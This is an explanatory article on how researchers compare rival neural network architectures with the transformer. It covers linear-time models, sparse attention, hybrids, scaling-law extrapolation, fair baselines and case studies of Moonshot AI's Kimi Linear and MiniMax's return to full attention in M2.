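# How AI Researchers Judge Rival Architectures and Their Safety

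## What is the dominant architecture, and what counts as a challenger?

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it performs and how they connect, as distinct from the data it learns from and the numerical weights it ends up with. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Researchers have proposed rivals ever since. Most are meant to be cheaper to run, others are meant to have abilities that transformers lack, and a few are said to be safer. Training a rival at full size is expensive, so researchers and laboratories mostly have to judge it from small experiments, theory and experience. How well they judge affects which systems come into use and how much people know about the risks.

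### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into next-token probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

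Attention is the part that most challengers want to change. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request, the key like a label on a drawer, and the value is what the drawer holds. The layer multiplies a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, where $d_k$ is the length of a key,

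$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the text "Time flies fast", the query of "fast" might score 2 against "Time", 1 against "flies" and 0 against "fast" itself. The softmax function raises the number e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. The weights are 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the new vector for "fast" consists mostly of information from "Time".

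In full attention, every token is compared this way with itself and every earlier token. A text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 comparisons and a text of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001,000, almost exactly four times as many, because there are twice as many tokens and each has on average twice as many predecessors. Only the attention step grows this way. The work of the feed-forward networks just doubles, which is why the problem is barely noticeable in short texts.

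The quadratic growth of attention's computation was hardly noticeable in 2017 either. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer, the older design that reads one token after another, $n d^2$, where $n$ is the length of the text and $d$ the length of the vectors. The ratio is $n/d$, so with vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs roughly a tenth as much computation as recurrence for a 50-token sentence and roughly 250 times as much for a text of 128,000 tokens. For very long sequences, they already suggested letting each token attend only to nearby tokens.

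Transformers also need more memory as the text gets longer. When a model extends "Time flies" to "Time flies fast", the keys and values of the first two tokens stay the same. Sebastian Raschka explains in *Coding the KV Cache in LLMs* that programs therefore store them in a key-value cache (KV cache) and compute new ones only for the newest token. His small demonstration generated 200 tokens about five times faster with the cache. But the cache grows with every token, and the model still has to read all of it to process each new one.

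Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* gives a formula for the size of the cache. By this formula, a model with 32 layers and 32 parallel attention units ("heads") per layer needs about half a megabyte per token if each key and value holds 128 two-byte numbers. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up about 64 gigabytes. Many current transformers need much less because their heads share keys and values or store them in compressed form, but their caches still grow with the length of the conversation.

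### The families of challengers

| Family | What it changes | What its advocates promise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-time models (Mamba, RWKV) | A memory of fixed size replaces the growing cache | Constant cost per token at any length, with a transformer's quality |
| Sparse attention | Each token attends to a selected part of the text | Almost the same quality for a fraction of the attention work |
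| Hybrids | Cheaper layers replace most full-attention layers | Most of the savings, without the loss of exact recall |
| Diffusion language models | The model fills in many tokens at once, over several rounds | Faster answers |
| Latent reasoning | The model reworks an internal numerical state before it answers | Strong reasoning from small networks |
| World models (Yann LeCun and others) | The model learns to predict what happens in an environment | Systems that foresee consequences and can plan |

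The case for linear-time models starts from a remark by Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*: attention is effective and inefficient for the same reason, that it "does not compress context at all". Their alternative, a state-space model, keeps a running summary $h$ of the text. In the later version Mamba-2 the update for each token is

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t x_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary is kept, and the second term adds the new token $x_t$. Mamba's main innovation was to make the update depend on the token's content, so the model can keep relevant information and ignore the rest. A summary of this kind would take about 32 megabytes in the imaginary model above, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million.

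Gu and Dao reported that their design had five times the generation throughput of similar-sized transformers, and that a 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim that RWKV-7, a recurrent design with the same constant memory, has the best multilingual results among models of about 3 billion parameters, despite training on much less data than its top competitors. The developers made these comparisons themselves, using models far smaller than the leading ones.

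Models with a fixed-size memory recall details poorly. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on identical data. The strongest Mamba-3 variant beat the transformer by an average of 2.2 points across standard language tests. But on a test of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 58.4 and the basic Mamba-3 scored 23.4. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9. Although they designed Mamba-3, Lahoti and colleagues predict that developers will use linear layers mostly inside hybrids.

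Hybrids save memory roughly in proportion to the full attention they remove. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports that models with full attention in one layer out of four use about a quarter of the usual memory at 128,000 tokens.

Sparse attention keeps the cache but reads less of it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, a small "lightning indexer" scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention step then uses only those with the highest scores. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) calculates that selecting 2,048 tokens from 128,000 lets the main step skip about 98.4 percent of the text. But the indexer still has to score every pair of tokens. Each score takes little compute, but the total grows with the square of the text's length, and in long enough texts it exceeds the compute used by the main attention step.

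Another family, the diffusion language model, starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over repeated rounds. Raschka compares 64 rounds with the 2,000 steps that an ordinary model needs for a 2,000-token answer. He also borrows an example of an error this method can cause. A model that has to choose between New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City may answer "New City" if it picks both words at once.

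In latent reasoning, a model keeps its intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of writing them as text. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only 7 million parameters, alternates between updating this internal state and updating its answer. It does very well for its size on Sudoku, mazes and similar grid puzzles, but it doesn't handle language, so it is weak evidence about how the method would work in a general-purpose model.

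World models instead learn to predict what will happen, including what would follow from an action nobody has taken yet. The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed such a programme as an alternative to language models in a 2022 article, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

### A matter of degree

A challenger is a design proposed as a replacement for the transformer or one of its main parts, though "main parts" is a loose term. Sparse attention was the only architectural change in DeepSeek-V3.2, and the developers added it by continuing to train an existing model. Few people would call the result a new architecture. Mamba-3 uses the overall layout of Llama, a well-known family of transformers, but replaces every attention layer with a different kind of layer. Diffusion models often change even less. LLaDA, the one Raschka tried, uses the Llama 3 architecture, lets each position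 attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and differs mainly in what it is trained to do.

Hybrids fall between transformers and their challengers, and experts classify them by intuition. Raschka regards Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state-space components and some other hybrids as state-space models with transformer components, but he grants that they could all go in one category. The label affects how predictions are judged. If a hybrid counts as an improved transformer, the researchers who expected transformers to last have been right so far, but if it counts as a new architecture, they have already been partly wrong. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether a model can still look up individual earlier tokens. All eleven high-performing open-weight models (those whose weights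 anyone can download) in its September 2026 comparison could. By that test, the transformer's core idea from 2017 remains dominant, even in models that no longer use full attention.

### Scaling laws and two ways of being wrong

Much of the argument about challengers concerns size. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes in order to predict the result of a larger one. A common form is

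$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ the amount of computation, $L_\infty$ a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and $a$ and $b$ constants that come out of the fit. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11 percent of the error above the floor. Two architectures give two curves, and the curves can cross, so a challenger that wins at small scale may lose at large scale or the other way round. Gu and Dao fitted theirs on models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Kimi K3, one of the models in the comparison by Tan and colleagues, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Carrying a lead across a gap of that size takes some faith.

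Researchers judging a challenger can dismiss one that is better than the existing design (false rejection) or adopt one that is not (false acceptance). The record gives some reason to fear false acceptance more. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who catalogued dozens of attempts to escape the quadratic cost of attention, concluded in mid-2023 that ordinary transformers "remain surprisingly competitive" and that no variant had displaced them outside a few niches. Hybrids have since spread, and on a broad definition they make up 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 that Tan and colleagues could classify. But the record probably makes sceptics look more accurate than they are, because somebody notices if a laboratory adopts a worse design and its next model disappoints, whereas no large training run exposes the mistake if everybody drops a better design after a small trial.

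### Sunk costs and switching costs

Laboratories have put years of work into transformers. This distorts their judgement if they let sunk costs, the money and effort that no choice can recover, influence their next decision. A rational decision does have to include switching costs, which are the future expense of moving to another design.

Suppose a laboratory has spent $50 million on software for running transformers. Switching to a challenger would save it $30 million over the coming years but require $20 million of new software. The $50 million is spent either way, so the laboratory should switch. If the new software cost $40 million, the laboratory should stay with transformers, and doing so would not be an example of the sunk cost fallacy.

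Real switching costs are easy to find. According to *KVBuffer* (2026), the main speed-ups in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models, mainly suit transformers with ordinary attention and center on the KV cache. A linear-time model has no such cache and needs other techniques. The money spent on the old software is sunk, but the software still works, and a challenger has to match it. From outside, a laboratory that stays with transformers for this sound reason looks much the same as one that stays because of what it has already spent.

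### Why safety is part of the question

A safety property is a feature that affects whether people can understand a system, oversee it or keep it from causing harm. Researchers have developed most tests and oversight methods for language models on transformers, because those were the models in use. Some of these methods would work on almost any architecture. For example, researchers can send a model dangerous requests and grade its answers without knowing how it works inside.

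Methods that examine a model's internals transfer less easily between architectures. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention "could yield more interpretable models", since one can inspect which tokens an attention head gives weight to, and they found heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. A linear-time layer blends past tokens into one summary, so it has no separate entries to inspect. Overseers also rely on the written steps in which many current models work towards an answer, and latent reasoning would remove those steps.

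Changing architecture therefore takes extra work on safety as well as software, because someone has to repeat or reinvent part of the testing. It also makes safety harder to compare. A shortage of tests on a challenger doesn't suggest that it is dangerous, but it leaves any claim that the design is safer with less supporting evidence than there is for the transformer's known faults.

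## How can two architectures be compared fairly?

Whether a rival architecture is worth switching to depends first on how much better it works than a transformer. Researchers can test this by training one model of each kind and comparing their loss, or prediction error, on text neither model has seen. They can attribute the difference to the architectures only if both models had the same data, computation, tuning effort and code quality.

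### What has to be equal

The order of the training text can affect a comparison even when both models read the same files. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-examined claims about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The code behind one new optimizer, Sophia, had not fully shuffled the text. This made the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for the standard optimizer, AdamW, much smaller than it is on shuffled text. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but on the incompletely shuffled text. When Wen and colleagues shuffled the text, Sophia brought no significant speed-up over AdamW in models under 500 million parameters.

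Losses per token are also not comparable between models that split text into different tokens, so Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, measure the error per byte of text instead. The number of parameters can be a poor measure of computation. Their model passes an internal state from each token to the next, which adds only 0.3 percent to the parameters but roughly doubles the computation needed to train on each token. A comparison at equal size and equal data would therefore favor it, so Huang and colleagues compare it with transformers trained on about twice as much text, and it still performs better.

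Architectures that use equal computation can differ in running time and cost. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, software that speeds up attention without reducing the number of arithmetic operations. A rival architecture can need fewer operations than a transformer and still run more slowly if nobody has written comparable software for it.

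Equal tuning can mean giving both models the same settings or putting the same effort into finding the best settings for each. Wen and colleagues argue for equal effort. For example, the optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so any shared value handicaps at least one of them. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead gave every design the same settings, arguing that separate tuning would bring back the unequal treatment they wanted to remove. Both choices are defensible, but shared settings probably favour the transformer, because researchers mostly developed those settings on transformers.

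The code used to run a comparison can also determine its result. Zhao and colleagues put all their designs into one program, which could not support part of HyperConnections, a method of adding connections between layers, so they tested a reduced version. It did worse than an ordinary transformer at 1.2 billion parameters, and its training broke down at 3 billion. HyperConnections' inventors had reported success with the complete version in a far larger model, so this failure is weak evidence against their idea.

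### Compute-equivalent gain

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, because few people know whether an improvement of 0.05 is large. Researchers therefore often convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs $C/f(C)$ operations to reach the loss that the old method reaches with $C$. If the old method needs $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations and the new one needs $10^{18}$, the gain is 3.

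The gain can change with scale, and the scaling law introduced earlier shows why. Suppose the old method's error above the floor is $a_{old}C^{-b_{old}}$ and the new method's is $a_{new}C^{-b_{new}}$. Setting the old error at $C$ equal to the new error at $C/f(C)$ and solving for the gain gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a_{old}}{a_{new}}\right)^{1/b_{new}} C^{\,1-b_{old}/b_{new}}$$

If both methods have the same $b$, the exponent of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger $b$, the gain grows with computation. If it has the smaller $b$, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, at which point the old method is better.

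Gundlach and colleagues measured this for the change from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that predates the transformer, to a modern transformer. They trained both on the same web text. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes to set the learning rate for the main runs. The fitted value of $b$ was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The exponent in the formula is therefore about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in computation.

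The measured gains fit this pattern. To reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a stricter threshold of 2.5, which takes the LSTM roughly a hundred times more computation, it needed 29 times as much as the transformer. The gain is about 77 times when extrapolated to the amounts of computation developers used in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times for the same transition at similar scales.

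A laboratory that tested only at the easier threshold would have concluded that the transformer was about eight times as efficient. It would have chosen the right architecture but underestimated its advantage at full scale by a factor of ten. The same mistake does more harm to a challenger that starts out close to the transformer. If a challenger had a gain of 0.8 in a small test, meaning it needed 25 percent more computation than the transformer, most laboratories would drop it. But if its gain grew as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would reach about 5.5 after a thousandfold increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such designs may exist and that nobody would find them without large experiments.

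Small tests can still be useful. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, yet the difference between the two slopes was already clear. A laboratory can learn a lot from several small runs at different sizes, whereas a single comparison would mislead it. But extrapolating from the slopes is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language model training became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, mostly because of the transformer. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at a scale they had tested, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

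The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM can perform. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer version, after finding that two layers did worse, and removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The standard LSTM recipe includes dropout, but in their check it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5, so following the recipe would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage. They acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the gap or even change the slopes, and note that researchers took years to work out how best to scale transformers.

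### Why separate gains don't multiply

Many architecture papers rely on ablations, in which researchers remove or swap one component and measure the effect. Multiplying the separate gains can overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer by the gains from the components that distinguish a modern transformer from an early one, and got 21.7. The measured gain of the modern transformer over the LSTM was 7.9, which appears to be the same measurement as the 7.9 above. For the changes made since 2017 alone, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33.

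They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Somebody who judged engines this way would overestimate how much progress came from the engine, and would make the same error with the brakes and the gearbox. The components of a modern transformer also suit one another, so reverting any one of them does extra damage.

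Researchers often test a new kind of layer by putting it into an otherwise standard transformer, whose other parts were chosen to work with attention. The new layer may do worse there than it would in a model built around it. It is hard to tell how much worse without building that model, which is one reason advocates of a failed design can so often claim that it never had a proper trial.

### How careful baselines shrink claimed gains

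Researchers have also long made mistakes that favour the challengers. In the 2017 paper *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found that a carefully tuned ordinary LSTM beat newer recurrent designs that had supposedly improved on it. The inventors of those designs had compared them with badly tuned baselines. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from the 2017 paper.

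Transformers went through a similar check four years later. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 published modifications in one codebase, mostly on models of about 220 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly either small changes or ones that had been developed in the same codebase. They concluded that gains may depend heavily on details of the implementation. Many of the modifications may never have worked, or they may have worked only in the software where their inventors had spent months adjusting them.

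Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer modifications. They trained a transformer of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens, then scored each model on 12 standard language tests. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they trained the unmodified transformer three times with different random starting points. Its average accuracy was 48.2, 48.2 and 48.5 percent, so they treated gains of less than about half a percentage point as noise. Seven modifications made no detectable difference, six seemed better and six seemed worse.

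With 19 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one useless modification will pass. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two of the improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, then collapsed in all three training attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, sets the attention weights of less relevant tokens to exactly zero. It was 0.9 points better than the baseline at both sizes.

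Strict tests of this kind reduce false acceptances but make false rejections more likely. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained seven modifications at 3 billion parameters that had looked at least slightly better than the baseline at the smaller size, and all seven beat the baseline again. The best of them, a combination that several well-known transformers already use, had been statistically indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size, so a laboratory that kept only statistically secure winners would have discarded it. The evidence is thin, however, because they trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would make every modification look good.

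Ranking designs by loss can also miss a failure. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, the model's loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its average test accuracy fell by 16 points.

The study of optimizers by Wen and colleagues has the clearest numbers on tuning. Optimizers are separate from the architecture, but researchers test them in the same way, and many had claimed that their new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. For a model of 100 million parameters, correcting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

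No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. The advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved scores on standard tests. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicts that Muon, one of the best rivals, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A laboratory that relied on small tests could wrongly accept a rival whose advantage fades with size, the reverse of what happened with LSTMs.

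The prediction for Muon is an extrapolation, and at least one large developer has bet against it by training the Chinese model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon. Careful studies can also disagree. In a rival benchmark by Semenov and colleagues (2025), two other optimizers beat Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that the main reason is the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment, which was at least four times as large in their own experiments. Rankings partway through training are also unreliable, because some optimizers lead for most of a run and fall behind near the end, when the learning rate drops.

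### Diagnostic tasks

Average loss tells researchers little about what a model can't do, so they also use diagnostic tasks. These are small artificial exercises that each isolate one ability. In a copying task, the model must repeat a string of random tokens. In a recall task, it reads a list of pairs, such as names and phone numbers, and must then give the number for one name. In a state-tracking task, it reads a series of changes, such as swaps between three cups, one of which hides a ball, and must work out where the ball ends up.

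Copying is hard for any model with a fixed-size memory because that memory can hold only a limited amount of information. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), one head of linear attention with vectors of length $d$ is equivalent to a recurrent network whose memory holds $d^2+d$ numbers, or 4,160 when $d$ is 64. Suppose each number takes up 16 bits, and the model has to copy tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,536, which also carry 16 bits each. The head can then store at most 4,160 tokens, however well it has been trained. A whole model has many heads and can store more, but its capacity, unlike a transformer's cache, still doesn't grow with the text.

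Ordinary prose is easier to recall because much of it is predictable and a model can store it in compressed form. Recall suffers mainly with arbitrary details. A model with a fixed memory must select what to keep before the question arrives, whereas a transformer can still access the earlier text afterward.

In state tracking, by contrast, the model needs to remember only where the ball is now, so a small memory is enough, and a recurrent network can update it after every swap. A transformer has all the swaps in its cache but only a fixed number of layers to work out their combined effect, which may be too few for a long series. However, a recurrent layer that can only fade its old summary and add new information, as in the Mamba-2 formula given earlier, is poorly suited to swapping two entries. Newer update rules are more flexible. Gated DeltaNet, for example, can erase what its memory holds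 under a key before writing the new value. Since recall favours transformers and state tracking may favour recurrent designs, the choice of tasks can decide which architecture does better.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) presents a recall task that sharply separates the two groups. Its everyday example is "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a reader completes by finding the earlier "Granny" and copying the word after it. The task itself uses random vectors instead of words. The last vector resembles one earlier vector in a hidden way, and the model has to find that match and predict what followed it, without help from anything it memorised in training.

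Gonon and colleagues compared transformers with four attention-free designs (GRU, S4, H3 and Hyena) at 2.5 to 3 million parameters and equal computation. The transformers reached the lowest error that the noise in the data allowed. The other four got stuck at a much higher error, even with 30 times as many training steps. Developers had designed H3 and Hyena to do well on earlier recall tasks, so success on one diagnostic task may be weak evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure.

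The same doubt applies when an architecture fails a test. Gonon and colleagues chose their task so that transformers would reliably develop a particular attention mechanism, and they note that the hidden resemblance is an especially natural signal for attention. They also tested older designs and did not include Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. The task does seem to teach something general, because a transformer trained on it later learned to classify handwritten characters with at most a third of the usual computation. But the results show a weakness in only four designs at a tiny scale, which is not enough to show that attention is indispensable.

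### What controlled studies of hybrids found

Hybrids are harder to test because the word covers a huge number of designs. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a hybrid as a choice of which layers keep full attention. If a 32-layer model keeps full attention in eight layers, there are more than ten million ways to choose those eight, even before choosing a type of layer that uses less compute for the rest. A bad result for one hybrid is therefore weak evidence against the others.

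*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares full attention with four types of linear attention in models of about 350 million parameters, trained on the same data for up to 15 billion tokens. The hybrids, with one full-attention layer in every three, often had lower loss, but the models with only linear layers were faster. Which is better depends on how much extra loss a user would accept for more speed, and a more careful experiment can't settle that.

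The most detailed of these studies, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compares a full-attention transformer with six hybrids. In each hybrid, every second layer uses a mechanism that needs less compute. Three have sliding-window attention, in which a token attends to only the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three have recurrent layers such as Mamba-2. All seven designs had almost the same ordinary loss. They differed widely early in training on a measure of how well they used long documents, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst. With enough training, the differences nearly disappeared.

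To find out why, Qiao and colleagues took trained hybrids and limited either the efficient layers or the full-attention layers to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the efficient layers made little difference, even when these were recurrent layers that could in principle retain information from the whole text. Limiting the full-attention layers made the models much worse at using long documents, so full attention was evidently doing nearly all the long-distance retrieval. Qiao and colleagues think a large window slows the learning of this retrieval, because when most of the information a model needs is already within the window, training does little to teach it to retrieve from further back.

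A laboratory that stopped training early would therefore have rejected the wide-window hybrid for a weakness that was mostly temporary. Testing at a single size could also have misled it. On RULER, which tests how well models find and use information in long texts, the hybrid with the 128-token window scored 35.3 and the transformer 25.1 when both had about 220 million parameters. At about 660 million, the transformer led slightly, 47.2 to 46.1. Qiao and colleagues then removed the position information from the hybrid's full-attention layers, and its score rose to 52.9. They don't report the same change for the pure transformer, so part of the hybrid's lead may come from the extra tuning.

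These results make it hard to treat a hybrid's success as evidence against attention, since the attention layers accounted for most of the difference between good and bad models. The results also come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Small-scale tests have misled developers of hybrids before, as the Chinese laboratory MiniMax discovered.

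## How do laboratories decide whether to adopt a new design?

Training a leading language model twice, once with each architecture, would answer most of the questions that small tests leave open, but hardly any laboratory can afford it. Laboratories therefore test a new design in stages and spend more on it each time it passes. They rarely publish their full procedure, but several Chinese laboratories release long technical reports with their models' weights, and the steps in these reports are similar.

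### From small tests to a finished product

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is a well-documented example. It is a linear-time layer from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describe a hybrid of 48 billion parameters that combines KDA with full attention. Each KDA head keeps a memory matrix $S$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^T$$

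The factor $\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ fades the old memory, the bracket erases what the memory holds under the new token's key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$. The number $\beta_t$ sets how thoroughly the layer erases and rewrites. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that KDA extends, fades a head's whole memory at one rate. KDA has a separate rate for each row of the matrix, so it can drop some information quickly and keep the rest.

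Laboratories start with the tests that take the least compute. *Kimi Linear* tested two-layer networks on three tasks: copying a sequence in reverse order, recall, and tracking the state of 64 separate stacks of items. KDA was the most accurate layer on all three, and Mamba-2 failed all of them. If a design can't learn such tasks, or has a clearly higher loss than the baseline in a small language model, a laboratory has little reason to pay for a larger run.

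The laboratory next trains models of increasing size. Moonshot trained full-attention models at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters (those used for each token), and searched for the best settings at each size. It then trained the hybrids with those same settings, which gave the existing design the advantage in tuning. At this stage, a laboratory drops a new design if its lead shrinks as the models grow or if its training becomes unstable.

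A design that passes earlier tests is then tried in a model large enough to be useful. Moonshot trained three models of 48 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens each: one with full attention, one hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and one hybrid with KDA. It compared them again after fine-tuning on example answers, and on texts of 128,000 tokens. It also put the KDA hybrid and the full-attention model through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The main reason to drop a design at this stage is a weakness that doesn't show up in average loss, such as missing a fact in a long document or failing at problems that take many steps.

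Engineers also have to check that the design saves money in the software that trains and runs the model. It may not if it makes prefix caching harder. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, as each new turn of a conversation does, a server can reuse the keys and values that a transformer stored for that text. With a linear-time layer, the server can reuse its earlier work only if it saved a copy of the layer's summary at the right point in the text.

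A design that saves memory but loses prefix caching could easily end up more expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the price of the company's large July 2026 model as $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are already cached, and reports that over 90 percent of input in coding work comes from the cache. At exactly 90 percent, the average price is $0.57, and without caching it would be more than five times as high. These are prices, not Moonshot's costs, but they give an idea of how much caching can save. Moonshot had to develop a caching method for KDA and contributed it to vLLM.

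### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, has decided the same question three times. Its models Text-01 and M1 combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a linear-time layer. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. So many people asked about the change that the head of M2's pre-training published an explanation.

In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun recalls that when MiniMax developed Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, as did the company's smaller hybrids. At a larger scale, the hybrid turned out to have clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model must combine several facts in sequence. For example, it may have to find who wrote a book in one document and where that author was born in another.

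MiniMax then built tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention again. But Sun didn't know whether good results on these tests would still predict good results in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. He admits that MiniMax had not run the experiments that would answer these questions. M2's return to full attention was therefore mostly a decision not to risk a large model on a design whose faults had been hard to detect. MiniMax may have rejected a design that would have worked, but finding out would have been too expensive.

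Sun gives several reasons why testing a new design takes so many resources. Harder tasks need far more computation before a difference between two models can be distinguished from chance, which he finds ironic, since laboratories study more efficient attention because computation is scarce. Some faults appear only at scale, such as the serious numerical precision problems MiniMax had during M1's reinforcement learning. The training data also keeps changing, and he warns that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

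He also thought that linear attention software was immature. In theory, linear attention starts to need less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice, many linear designs spent much of their time moving data while the processors sat idle, and they were more sensitive to rounding. He considered these problems solvable and said that MiniMax was still working on attention that needs less computation.

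### What MiniMax tested for M2

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report, gives scores for one alternative design, a hybrid with sliding-window attention. It gives none for linear attention at M2's size or for the multi-hop deficits of Text-01, so it doesn't show that MiniMax chose M2's design because linear attention lost a trial.

The comparison was a large one. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion of them for each token. MiniMax took full-attention models and continued their training as hybrids, for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the proportion of sliding-window attention, mixed the two kinds both between layers and within them, and changed how the models represent position. Every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the text. The published tables compare full attention with one sliding-window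 version, without its window size or ratio of layers. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| **Before fine-tuning** | | |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, the same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating from English into a language described in the text | 44.8 | 27.2 |
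| **After fine-tuning** | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| GAIA (tasks for AI assistants) | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| τ²-Bench, retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A laboratory that looked only at the short tests would have seen no difference. The losses on long texts before fine-tuning are large and hard to attribute to chance. The evidence is less clear after fine-tuning, when full attention scored higher on five of the seven tests of practical tasks but about five points lower on the other two. The version of GAIA used had 103 questions, so the gap of 1.9 points amounts to two questions.

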